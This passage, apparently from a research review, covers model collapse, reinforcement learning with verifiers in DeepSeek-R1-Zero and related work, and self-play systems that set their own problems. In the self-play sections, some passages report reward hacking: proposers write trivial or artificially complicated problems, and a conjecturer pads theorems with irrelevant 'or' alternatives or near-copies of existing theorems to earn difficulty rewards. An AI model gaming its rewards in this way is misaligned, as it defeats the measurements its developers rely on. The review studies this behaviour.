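A simple case shows why. Suppose each generation estimates the average of some quantity from n new samples, which the previous generation's model produced. With replacement, every generation adds a fresh sampling error of the same size, so after g generations the expected squared error is g times the original. With accumulation, the new samples make up only 1/g of the data, so their error counts for less each time. The total is then the original error multiplied by

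1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/g²

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) argues that this limit applies well beyond simple cases. The table gives the squared error relative to the first generation, which trained on n real samples.

| Generation | Replace old data | Add to old data | Same total amount, all real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
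| 2 | 2 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 | 0.01 |

Keeping the real data as generated data accumulates prevents the error from growing without limit, but it does not make the generated data useful. In this example, no later generation does better than the first.

The last column helps explain a continuing dispute. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) concludes that mixing in real data does not generally prevent collapse unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. One of its experiments fixed the total at 500 examples, so each synthetic example replaced a real one, and compared the results with training on real data alone. The "add to old data" column shows a severe failure by that standard, but a success by the standard of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who asked whether error grows without limit. *Position* (2025), a paper about what "model collapse" means, notes that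 the share of real data also falls towards zero when data accumulates. A fixed share of real data is therefore enough to prevent runaway error in some settings, but it isn't always necessary.

Later findings are consistent in the two extreme cases, where synthetic data is either unfiltered or perfectly verified. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that models trained only on unfiltered output from their predecessors eventually get worse. In simulations for *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), models trained on perfectly verified synthetic data did as well as models trained on the same amount of clean data.

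Imperfect verifiers give mixed results. In the same simulations, one weak verifier worked best when it selected around 10,000 examples, and selecting more made the model worse. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses linear regression, a much simpler model than a neural network. It finds that retraining on verified data can improve or harm the model, depending on the amount of data and the verifier's bias and strictness.

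The evidence from practice is more encouraging than the theory of unfiltered data suggests. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites studies in which a verified subset of synthetic data greatly outperformed unverified synthetic data and, in some settings, the full set of human-written examples. This fits Singh and colleagues' results in mathematics. There is less reason for optimism about essays or advice, which have no reliable verifier.

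### How much human text is left

The question matters more as developers use up human text. Epoch AI's projection that they will have used all of it by 2032 comes from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024). The paper estimates the supply at 300 trillion tokens, adjusted for quality and repeated training on the same text, but the 90% confidence interval runs from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

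The projection assumes that the trends of 2024 continue. The stock could run out sooner if developers train models on far more text than is efficient for the models' size. Once the stock runs out, developers can keep mixing the old text with synthetic data, but they will be short of new human text, which could give a model information found in neither the old text nor its own calculations.

Microsoft used synthetic data throughout the training of Phi-4, including pretraining, according to its 2024 technical report. When a stronger model writes the data, however, the weaker model is not learning from its own output. Singh and colleagues found that a smaller PaLM 2 model learned more from a larger model's solutions than from its own, probably because the larger model had solved more of the problems.

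Synthetic text may also work best alongside human text. Su and colleagues trained GPT-2 on mixtures of generated and real web text, and mixtures with 25% or 50% generated text led to higher GLUE scores than either kind alone. The experiment used one small model that had already learned from human text, so it does not show how far generated text could extend the remaining supply of human text for a large model.

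## Whether trial and error adds reasoning or draws out what pretraining put there

In filtered self-training, a verifier contributes a few bits of information per solution and the model supplies the rest. Reinforcement learning with a verifier also trains the model on solutions it writes itself. This training might build new abilities, as it did for AlphaZero, or only make the model reliably use its existing ones, which researchers call elicitation. Much of the debate concerns DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the smaller models that other groups trained in the same way.

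### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

Guo and colleagues started from DeepSeek-V3 Base, a model with 671 billion parameters that uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek had pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. For reinforcement learning, they assembled about 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 programming problems, 22,000 science questions and 15,000 logic questions. They left out mathematical proofs because these were hard to check.

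The model received one reward for a correct answer and an equal reward for putting its reasoning between the required markers. Neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning.

DeepSeek's algorithm, which compares the 16 outputs for each question with one another, is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). If output i earns reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

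Suppose all 16 outputs for a question follow the format, so that only their accuracy differs.

| Correct outputs out of 16 | Advantage of each correct output | Advantage of each wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |

Training therefore reinforces a rare success much more strongly than a routine one. The same advantage applies to the whole output, so training also reinforces any mistaken steps in a solution that reached the right answer.

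Training then maximises the average of

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aᵢ) − β · D

Here ρᵢ is the output's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. Raising ρᵢ increases the objective when the advantage is positive and decreases it when the advantage is negative. The clip function removes the benefit of moving ρᵢ above 1 + ε or below 1 − ε, which keeps each update small. D measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy, and β sets how heavily that distance is penalized. Guo and colleagues set β to 0.001 and replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the model could move far from its starting point over 10,400 steps.

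### What changed during training

The main test was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students. The first version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that average accuracy rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The version in *Nature* reports a final accuracy of 77.9%, about twice the human competitors' average of 37.8%. Taking the most common of several answers raised the score to 86.7%. In the MATH collection, accuracy rose most on the hardest problems, from about 55% to 90%.

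The 2024 AIME took place before the base model's knowledge cutoff of July 2024, so some answers could have been in the pretraining text. DeepSeek removed about six million mathematical texts that shared a ten-word sequence with test material, but Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this filter misses paraphrases. The 2024 Chinese high-school olympiad is a better check because it came after the cutoff. R1-Zero scored 88.1% on it, compared with 43.2% for DeepSeek-V3, a conventionally fine-tuned model built on the same base, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain most of the improvement.

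R1-Zero's responses also grew to thousands of tokens as it checked its steps and tried other approaches. Guo and colleagues attribute this growth to the model's own adaptation rather than to outside changes. But length and accuracy both jumped at training step 8,200, when the researchers doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens.

Three experts chose words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" to measure reflection. The count of these words rose five- to sevenfold during training, although longer responses would contain more of them even if the model reflected no more often. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became common after step 8,000. The higher length limit may have contributed to that last increase.

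The most famous example in *DeepSeek-R1* comes from partway through training, when the model was solving an equation with nested square roots. It wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back over its steps. The paper presents this as a sign that a model given the right incentives develops advanced strategies by itself. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek reduced its anthropomorphic descriptions after peer review, but the example remained in the *Nature* version.

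One transcript cannot show where the behaviour came from, because a base model might write such a passage too. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found reflective passages in base models' correct solutions to the hardest AIME problems. They also cite three earlier studies that traced reflection to base models. These findings contradict the claim that R1-Zero invented reflection, though the increase in reflection during training is still evidence of change.

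### What the base model contributed

Guo and colleagues write that the worked reasoning in the pretraining text let the base model produce plausible solutions, which reinforcement learning could identify and improve. They used ordinary web pages and e-books for pretraining and did not deliberately add synthetic data. But some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from those models indirectly.

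To test whether gains from reinforcement learning depended on long reasoning transcripts from o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, researchers trained Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, a month before o1 came out. After about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME and 18.1% on the 2025 AIME. The version that Alibaba had fine-tuned to follow instructions scored 7.9% and 4.6%. The transcripts were therefore not necessary for a gain. Output from earlier models may still have helped, and the model, which specialised in mathematics, had already been trained on a great deal of human mathematics.

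The base model's size also mattered. In early experiments, reinforcement learning did not meaningfully improve the AIME performance of a 7-billion-parameter model or a 16-billion-parameter one, and both began to repeat themselves as their responses grew longer. Models with 32 billion parameters or more improved substantially. Qwen2-Math-7B also improved, so size cannot be the only factor. That model's mathematical pretraining may have made up for its small size.

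DeepSeek also tried to copy AlphaZero's method more closely by searching over parts of an answer. Text has far more possible continuations than a board game, and the researchers could not train a network to judge partial answers well enough to guide the search. GRPO does not search this way and can only reweight answers the model has written. But each update changes what the model is likely to write next, and many small updates could still lead to new kinds of answers.

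DeepSeek's results show that a strong base model can learn to reason much better without a separate collection of worked solutions, but not that reinforcement learning alone can produce reasoning. Guo and colleagues conclude that pretrained models already have substantial potential to reason, and that hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computation can draw it out.

### Counting attempts instead of averages

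A rise in average accuracy can mean either that a model has gained a new ability or that it uses an old one more often. To distinguish the two, researchers use pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a base model has a 1% chance per attempt of solving each of 100 problems. After training, it has a 90% chance on each of 60 of them and no chance on the other 40.

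| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 54% |
| 16 | 15% | 60% |
| 64 | 47% | 60% |
| 256 | 92% | 60% |

The base model overtakes the trained one at 92 attempts. Training made the model far more useful to someone who wants a single answer, but it also removed solutions that the base model could occasionally find.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern across mathematics, programming and problems that include images. In mathematics, they compared base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama families with versions that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more than its trained version when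 both had 128 attempts at each problem.

The researchers also found that as a model trained, its average accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share it could solve within 256 attempts fell. On the 2024 AIME, the base model could solve almost every problem that its trained version solved. The base model also gave a high probability to the trained model's solutions, although the researchers tested this on only two AIME problems.

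Some correct answers could be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the written reasoning on problems that a model answered correctly in fewer than 5% of attempts. On the school mathematics set GSM8K, they found at least one valid solution for 24 of the base model's 25 such problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. On AIME, they found one for 5 of the base model's 6 problems and 4 of the trained model's 6, leaving aside one ambiguous case. Programming results followed the same pattern, and a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

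Another possible explanation is that training makes a model's answers less varied. Yue and colleagues increased the randomness of a trained model's choices to match the base model's. This helped slightly but did not close the gap. Sampling 32 answers per question during training instead of 8 also helped a little.

The measure can detect when a model gains new abilities. A model distilled from R1, meaning fine-tuned on R1's solutions, solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. Guo and colleagues also found that distillation led to higher average accuracy than reinforcement learning. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 47.0% on the 2024 AIME after reinforcement learning and 72.6% after distillation from R1. But these results don't explain how R1 became able to produce its solutions.

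A more basic problem with treating pass@k as a limit on ability is that a program picking tokens at random would solve every problem given astronomically many attempts, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge. Pass@k can therefore be used to compare what models find within a particular number of attempts, but not to establish that an ability is wholly present or absent. Many attempts are also of little use to someone who cannot recognise the right answer among 256.

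Yue and colleagues' results are good evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning often narrows the range of problems a model can solve. Their stronger conclusion, that the base model sets an upper bound on what the trained model can solve, goes beyond what their experiments show. The largest model in their main experiments had 32 billion parameters, and they left open whether a model trained for much longer could overtake the base model.

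### Rewards that contain no information

If reinforcement learning mainly draws out existing abilities, a poor reward might sometimes be enough to do so. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards and tested it on 500 problems from the MATH collection (MATH-500). The model scored 49.4% before training.

| What earned the reward | Gain after 300 steps, in percentage points |
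|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the original model gave most often | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer that the model often gave | 24.1 |
| A coin toss, regardless of the answer | 21.4 |
| Any answer written in a box | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin toss contained no information about mathematics, so the model could not have learned any from them. Yet they produced a gain almost three quarters as large as the gain from correct rewards.

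By contrast, OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI improved significantly only with correct rewards. Random and wrong rewards also generally failed to help Meta's Llama models, and sometimes made them worse. The gains from two earlier methods that used very weak training signals also depended on using Qwen.

Shao and colleagues suggest that random rewards work through clipping. Suppose ε is 0.2, which sets the limits at 0.8 and 1.2 times a token's starting probability. A token that starts at 0.90 can never reach its upper limit of 1.08, because a probability can't exceed 1. If random updates push it below its lower limit of 0.72, clipping cancels further pushes down but still allows pushes back up. A token that starts at 0.05 can cross either limit, so clipping restrains it in both directions. On balance, training makes choices that were already likely even more likely.

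Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B already wrote Python code as part of its reasoning in 65% of its answers, even though it could not run the code. Under the uninformative rewards, that share rose to over 90%. Answers with code were initially right 60.9% of the time, and answers without it 28.0%. If those rates had stayed the same, using code in every answer would have raised the score from 49.4% to 60.9%. That increase is only about half the gain from random rewards, so something else must also have improved.

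Leaked test problems are another possible explanation. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, according to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026). *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) concludes that leaked problems explain most of Qwen's gains from false rewards. In its test on new arithmetic problems generated by a program, correct rewards produced steady improvement, while random and wrong rewards did not. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) distinguishes getting better at returning an answer from getting better at solving new problems.

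Shao and colleagues' own results also support this account. On the 2025 AIME, whose questions were newer than any of the models' training data, weak and false rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better. On the 2024 AIME, random and wrong rewards each added 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct ones.

Neither explanation has settled the matter. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that training on random rewards mainly changes how widely a model spreads its choices. *Checking the Checkers* describes evidence that the clipping effect is too small to carry a training signal, and that some models outside the Qwen family also improve. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found that wrong rewards also helped the newer Qwen3-8B. It names contamination as the suspected cause, but its tests suggested that memorised answers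 played a smaller part in that model.

Some reported gains may also reflect poor measurement of the model before training. Shao and colleagues found Qwen2.5-Math-7B so sensitive to its instructions that even an irrelevant prompt could give it a high score before training. In a critique of several such papers, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat the original model with a few worked examples in its prompt, which requires no training.

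The experiments with false rewards show that researchers can easily mistake drawing out an existing ability for teaching a new one, particularly with Qwen models and old tests. They do not show that correct rewards are unnecessary, because correct rewards again outperform false ones on fresh problems.

### Small changes at critical points

Other experiments compare models before and after training, token by token. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) gave base and trained models identical text to continue and measured how much their predictions differed. At position t, the difference is

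D = Σ p_trained(v) · log [p_trained(v) / p_base(v)]

where the sum runs over every possible next token v. The difference was largest near the start of a response and fell sharply afterwards, even when the base model had written the text. The opening tokens seem to act as a cue for a particular way of working. When the researchers supplied a suitable cue, the base version of Qwen3-14B came close to the accuracy of the trained model on MATH-500.

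*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that most of a trained model's reasoning behaviour can be recovered by keeping only the strongest direction of the change that training made to its parameters. Tokens from this simplified model could also steer the base model towards similar solutions, which suggests that training adjusted a few important choices and left most of the text unchanged.

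This is some of the most direct evidence for elicitation, because a few tokens are too little text to teach a model mathematics. But small changes can still matter a great deal, since a single token can determine whether a model stops or checks its work, and a user may not know which cue to supply. The result for Qwen3-14B also comes from a test on which the base model was already strong, so it doesn't show what training adds on problems that the base model can't solve with any cue.

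### Longer training and harder problems

The distinction between improving old skills and creating new ones is less clear when a problem needs many steps. Suppose a model gets each step right 40% of the time, and training raises this to 98%.

| Steps in the problem | Success before training | Success after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 98% |
| 5 | 1% | 90% |
| 20 | About 1 in 91 million | 67% |

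*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses theory and experiments to argue that reinforcement learning can improve basic skills that a model sometimes gets right, and so assemble longer solutions that the base model did not produce. For example, a base model might be capable of each step in a 20-step solution, yet be too unreliable to complete all 20 in any realistic number of attempts. Training could then make the full solution achievable only by making the model's existing skills more reliable.

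Another reply to Yue and colleagues comes from *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), which trained a small model for far longer than usual on a wide range of tasks. They report that the trained model outperformed its base model at many values of k, including on tasks that the base model failed however many attempts it made. They also found that the gains depended on both how long the model was trained and how well the base model could already do a task.

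Running the same procedure for longer was not enough. The related paper *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a run in which programming scores suddenly collapsed, and others in which progress stopped while the model moved rapidly away from its reference copy. The researchers restarted progress by resetting the reference copy and the training algorithm's stored state. DeepSeek had also updated its reference copy regularly. A short run, or one that keeps a model close to its starting point, is therefore a weak test of what reinforcement learning can eventually achieve.

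The NVIDIA researchers who developed ProRL report that its gains eventually leveled off. Their next method, BroRL, samples many more attempts per problem, which makes rare successes easier to find.

More samples cannot help with a problem that is far beyond the model. For such problems, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes training the model on a sequence of easier problems that leads up to the hard ones. The method succeeds if the model can then solve problems that it previously failed with the same large number of attempts. Ran-Milo and colleagues proved this idea for a simple puzzle, and the paper extends it to practical models.

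Experiments on public language models cannot fully settle the dispute, because researchers rarely know everything in the pretraining data. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* avoids this difficulty by using artificial problems built from known basic operations. This let the researchers vary the pretraining data separately from the problems used in reinforcement learning. They counted a problem as solved if any of 128 attempts succeeded, so a model that only became more consistent on problems it could already solve would gain little.

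Reinforcement learning extended the models' abilities to problems that combined more operations only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the practice problems were difficult but within reach. When a model had already mastered the problems, further practice mostly made it more consistent.

These results explain much of the disagreement. Yue and colleagues used models trained on standard problem sets, and the base models could already solve many of those problems occasionally. ProRL trained for longer and on more varied tasks, some of which its base model could not do. Reinforcement learning can therefore add reasoning in the practical sense that a model learns to solve problems it could not solve before, but in the available evidence from language models, it builds on skills from pretraining. In the controlled experiments, those skills came from artificial data, so they did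 not have to come from people. In R1-Zero, they came largely from human text, and people also wrote most of the problems on which it improved.

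## How models set their own problems, and why they stall

A model eventually has little left to learn from a fixed collection of problems, such as the one used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero. A model that writes its own problems could keep making them harder as it improves. In practice, most such systems improve for a few rounds and then level off or get worse.

### Three kinds of task from one program

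The Absolute Zero Reasoner uses one pretrained language model as both proposer and solver. Each task involves a short Python program, an input, and the program's output for that input. Zhao and colleagues create three kinds of task by hiding either the program, the input, or the output. The examples below use a program that adds up the digits of a number.

| Kind of task | What the solver sees | What it must supply | Example |
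|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Program and input | The output | For 472, the answer is 13 |
| Abduction | Program and output | Any input that gives this output | For 13, both 472 and 49 are correct |
| Induction | Some input–output pairs and a description | A program that also fits hidden pairs | From 472 → 13 and 50 → 5, write the program |

To set a deduction or abduction task, the model reads several earlier tasks and an instruction to write something different, then writes a program and an input. Python runs the program on the input, and the output completes the task. The system rejects programs that crash, return nothing, use risky packages or give different outputs on two runs. For an induction task, the model takes an existing program and writes new inputs and a description, and Python computes the outputs. The solver sees only half of the input-output pairs, so it cannot pass by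 writing a program that lists the answers it was shown.

Because Python computes the outputs, the model can set problems it cannot yet solve. For example, a program that scrambles a list in several stages is easy to write, but working out which list would produce a given result is much harder.

The model then attempts the tasks, and reinforcement learning updates it in both roles at once. A correct answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong answer −0.5 and a badly formatted one −1. Training compares each reward with the average for the same role and kind of task, so that it does not favor easy kinds of task over hard ones.

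### Which problems earn a reward

Absolute Zero's proposer earns one minus the solver's success rate, or nothing if the solver always or never succeeds. R-Zero, another system from 2025, trains a challenger to write problems and a separate solver to answer them. Its challenger's basic reward is

1 − 2|p − ½|

where p is the solver's success rate. R-Zero also subtracts a penalty for repetitive problems.

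| Successes in 8 tries | Absolute Zero proposer's reward | R-Zero challenger's basic reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

Absolute Zero's formula favours problems that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time, compared with half for R-Zero. Problems that the solver rarely gets right can earn the highest rewards, but they often produce no successes at all and so earn nothing. If the solver's true chance of success is p, the average reward from eight tries is (1 − p) − (1 − p)^8, which is highest when p is about 26%.

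R-Zero has no program to compute the answers, so it treats the solver's most common answer as correct. This allows it to use questions written in ordinary language, but if most of the attempts share a mistake, training reinforces it. In R-Zero, p is the share of attempts that agree with the most common answer. The first row of the table cannot occur, because at least one attempt always gives that answer.

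### What the Absolute Zero Reasoner gained

Zhao and colleagues tested their models on three sets of programming problems and six sets of mathematics problems. The overall score is the average of the programming and mathematics averages.

| Model | Programming | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before self-play | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| The same model after self-play | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
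| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder before self-play | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| The same model after self-play | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| CodeR1, trained on 12,000 curated programming problems | 61.3 | 33.5 | 47.4 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, trained on 57,000 curated problems | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Alibaba's fine-tuned version | 56.3 | 37.0 | 46.7 |

The specialised coding model had the best overall score after self-play, 1.8 points above the best model trained on curated problems. It led by only 0.3 points in programming, and several models trained on curated mathematics problems beat it in mathematics. Still, its mathematics score rose a great deal, even though all its self-play tasks were about programs.

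The base models had already read large amounts of human code and mathematics, and much of the gain may come from making better use of that material. Alibaba's ordinary fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-7B produced nearly the same mathematics score as self-play. The tests also include MATH-500 and the 2024 AIME, on which even random rewards improved a related Qwen model. Self-play helped Llama-3.1-8B much less, raising its overall score from 16.0 to 19.2, while reinforcement learning on curated problems raised it to 20.5. Larger models gained more. Coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters improved by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points.

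Training the proposer contributed little to these gains. When Zhao and colleagues had the 7-billion-parameter base model write its own problems but rewarded it only for solving them, its overall score was 45.4 instead of 46.8. Removing the earlier tasks from the proposer's instructions lowered the score more, to 43.8, perhaps because the problems became less varied. Using only deduction tasks lowered it to 43.3.

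*CompassPlay* (2026) reran the experiment with the coding model. Training the proposer with Absolute Zero's reward gave an average of 47.7 on five mathematics tests, compared with 48.0 for training the solver alone. In programming, the scores were 56.9 and 55.0. The solver-only figures come from a single run, so these small differences are uncertain. Most of the benefit seems to come from practising on problems with checked answers, and much less from learning which problems to set.

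A game can supply new challenges without a proposer. In SPIRAL, another project from 2025, language models play against themselves at simple zero-sum games, including tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards. As in AlphaZero, the opponent improves along with the learner. SPIRAL reports that this practice also improved the models' scores on mathematics tests. People still choose the games, and the practice carries over only if a game exercises skills that are useful elsewhere.

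### How the loop breaks down

A reward for difficulty measures how often the solver fails, not whether it learns anything from a problem. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe several resulting failures in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*. Absolute Zero's proposer tends to write trivial programs that return their input. The proposer earns nothing for such a program once the solver has mastered it, but loses a point for a malformed task, so trivial programs may be a safe choice. R-Zero's overall performance peaks early and then declines.

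Proposers can also drift towards needlessly complicated problems. STP (Dong and Ma, 2025), a theorem-proving system, trains a prover together with a conjecturer. The conjecturer takes a theorem that the prover has already proved and a lemma from its proof, and writes a related theorem that the prover can barely prove. Dong and Ma had to add filters to remove inelegant, artificially complicated statements. Minimo, which starts from axioms, also produced longer conjectures instead of deeper ones.

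Both the proposer and the solver can lose variety. A proposer may write the same problem in slightly different forms, which is why R-Zero penalises repetition. A solver may become so consistent that it solves each problem every time or never. The proposer then gets zero reward for nearly every problem and can no longer learn which ones to write.

### A guide that judges the problems

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) tried to keep self-play improving for much longer. They chose 3,323 mathematical statements in Lean and set out to prove as many as possible. Their method uses a solver, a conjecturer and a guide. All three start from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained to write Lean proofs.

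In each round, the conjecturer takes every problem the solver has never solved and writes a simpler statement that should help with it. The solver attempts each original and new problem eight times, and Lean checks the proofs. The solver then trains on its correct proofs of problems it solved in at most half of its attempts. Leaving out the easier problems concentrates training on those it cannot yet solve reliably.

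The conjecturer's reward is the product of two scores. The difficulty score is one minus the solver's success rate on the new statement. It is zero if every attempt failed or if the statement was among the easiest 30% in that round. The guide's score is

relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

with a minimum of zero. The guide rates relevance to the original problem from 0 to 5 and the complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4. Redundancy is 1 if the statement includes unnecessary assumptions and 0 if it does not. A complexity rating of 3 or 4 reduces the whole score to zero.

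Suppose the solver proves a new statement in two of its eight attempts, and the statement is not among the easiest, so its difficulty score is 0.75. If the guide rates relevance at 4 and finds no complexity or redundancy, the guide score is 7 and the reward is 0.75 × 7 = 5.25. An equally difficult and relevant statement with a complexity rating of 3 gets a reward of 0. Training then rescales the rewards within each round to range from 0 to 1.

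The researchers compared the method with three forms of reinforcement learning on the original problems alone. They fitted this curve to the share of problems solved at least once:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is the number of outputs the model has generated, R₀ is the starting share and A is the limit the curve approaches. C_mid marks the midpoint of the rise, and B is its steepness. Self-play's limit was 7% higher than the best reinforcement learning method's, and self-play passed that method's limit in fewer than 80 rounds.

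After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model had solved more of the problems than a 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 did with four attempts at each. But the smaller model had made about 1,600 attempts at each problem while training on the same collection. The result shows that self-play is a good way to work through a particular set of hard problems, but it doesn't show that the smaller model had become the better prover in general. Self-play also beat repeated sampling from the untrained 7-billion-parameter model, so the extra attempts alone do not explain its success.

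Reinforcement learning alone left 1,346 problems unsolved after 4 million outputs. Self-play solved almost 10% of them in 8 million outputs. Some of that gain came from the extra outputs, and a second run of reinforcement learning would probably have solved a few of them by chance. But self-play made steady progress on these problems from the start. It also overtook STP on the full collection after about 1 million outputs.

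### What happened without the guide

When Bailey and colleagues removed the guide, the conjecturer began to collapse at around 4 million outputs. More than 80% of its statements came to have conclusions made of alternatives joined by "or", compared with fewer than 10% of the original problems, and the conclusions grew to nearly ten times their usual length. A statement of the form "A or B or C" is true if any one part is true, so the conjecturer may have learned to make easy theorems look difficult by adding irrelevant alternatives.

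These statements gave the solver more problems that it could sometimes solve, but did not help it solve more of the original ones. The loss was modest, with a fitted limit of 65.5% without the guide and 67.1% with it. Refitting the curve to random halves of the data changed the limit by about 1.1 points, so the 1.6-point difference is not much larger than the method's uncertainty.

Tying the new statements to unsolved problems may matter more. When the conjecturer had neither these problems nor the guide, the system did no better than reinforcement learning alone. A frozen conjecturer that still saw the unsolved problems did better, but not as well as a trained conjecturer without the guide. The solver soon mastered the kinds of problem the frozen conjecturer wrote. AlphaProof also uses a fixed model to write practice problems when it trains on a difficult theorem.

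The solver's training method also mattered. With CISPO, a relative of DeepSeek's GRPO, the solver's attempts quickly became almost identical, so most problems had a success rate of zero or one. The conjecturer then stopped learning, and self-play did almost no better than CISPO alone.

Human input shaped both the problems and the guide. Most of the original problems came from a collection of school to undergraduate mathematics that others had translated into Lean. Bailey and colleagues developed the guide's instructions by running a long test, looking through the generated problems for flaws and telling the guide to score problems with those flaws lower. The guide can therefore recognise the kinds of bad problem that people have already noticed. It does not learn during training, but the researchers expect it will have to for the hardest problems, because what makes a useful stepping stone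 will change as the solver improves.

### Choosing problems that teach something

*CompassPlay* proposes replacing the difficulty reward with an estimate of what the solver would learn. For each new problem that the solver sometimes solves, it computes the gradient of the solver's loss on a verified solution, g, and compares it with the gradient on reference problems, g_ref:

reward = (g · g_ref) / (‖g‖ ‖g_ref‖)

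The reward is 1 if the two gradients point in the same direction, so a small training step on the new problem would also help with the reference problems. It is 0 if they are at right angles. Cowsik and colleagues' reward for self-play from random parameters also compares directions, but uses the learner's own recent progress as the reference.

The programming experiment used 32 mathematics problems with solutions as its reference, and the proposer never saw them. Compared with Absolute Zero's reward, the new one raised the average score from 56.9 to 58.4 in programming and from 47.7 to 50.4 in mathematics. Each figure is an average of three runs, and the mathematics results varied by about as much as the gain. The new reward also introduces information about the target skill, which Absolute Zero had excluded from training.

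In a similar experiment in Lean, the reference was the solver's own proof of a theorem that the conjecturer could see. This led to a new kind of reward hacking, and 96% of the eligible statements by round 75 were close copies of the theorem they were supposed to build on. The researchers then multiplied the reward by a measure of how much a statement's wording differed from the theorem's, and the rate of copying fell below 0.5%. With this correction, the solver had proved 2,031 of Bailey and colleagues' problems after 150 rounds, compared with 2,010 for the difficulty reward. It reached 2,010 with 40% less computing time, although the researchers ran each method only once.

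Liu and colleagues argue more generally that self-play stalls when the learnable information in its data stops increasing from one round to the next. They measure this information as epiplexity, the amount of structure that a learner with limited computation can extract from the data. When one model proposes, solves and verifies problems, all three roles draw on the same pretrained parameters. Self-play can turn what the model learned in pretraining into useful practice, but without outside input it eventually stops producing new kinds of practice.

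They tested the idea on Absolute Zero's three kinds of task. Induction tasks contained much more learnable information than the other two, and stronger proposers generally wrote more informative tasks. Larger solvers extracted more from the same data, but beyond a certain size the measured amount fell, possibly because they memorised the examples. During repeated self-play, the amount of learnable information rose and fell sharply, while the solver got worse and the problems became repetitive.

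The experiments were small and do not prove that a lack of learnable information caused the decline. Liu and colleagues also accept that not all learnable information helps with a task. Copies of a known theorem contain little new structure, which fits their account, but a long list of alternatives might contain plenty of structure that is useless for proving other theorems. A system therefore needs information relevant to its goals, and the best results in theorem proving came from tying new problems to particular targets.

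Liu and colleagues recommend improving the proposer and verifier along with the solver, giving the model more parameters or more time to reason as its data becomes richer, and having the system look for outside information suited to its current weaknesses.

### When new theorems can keep coming

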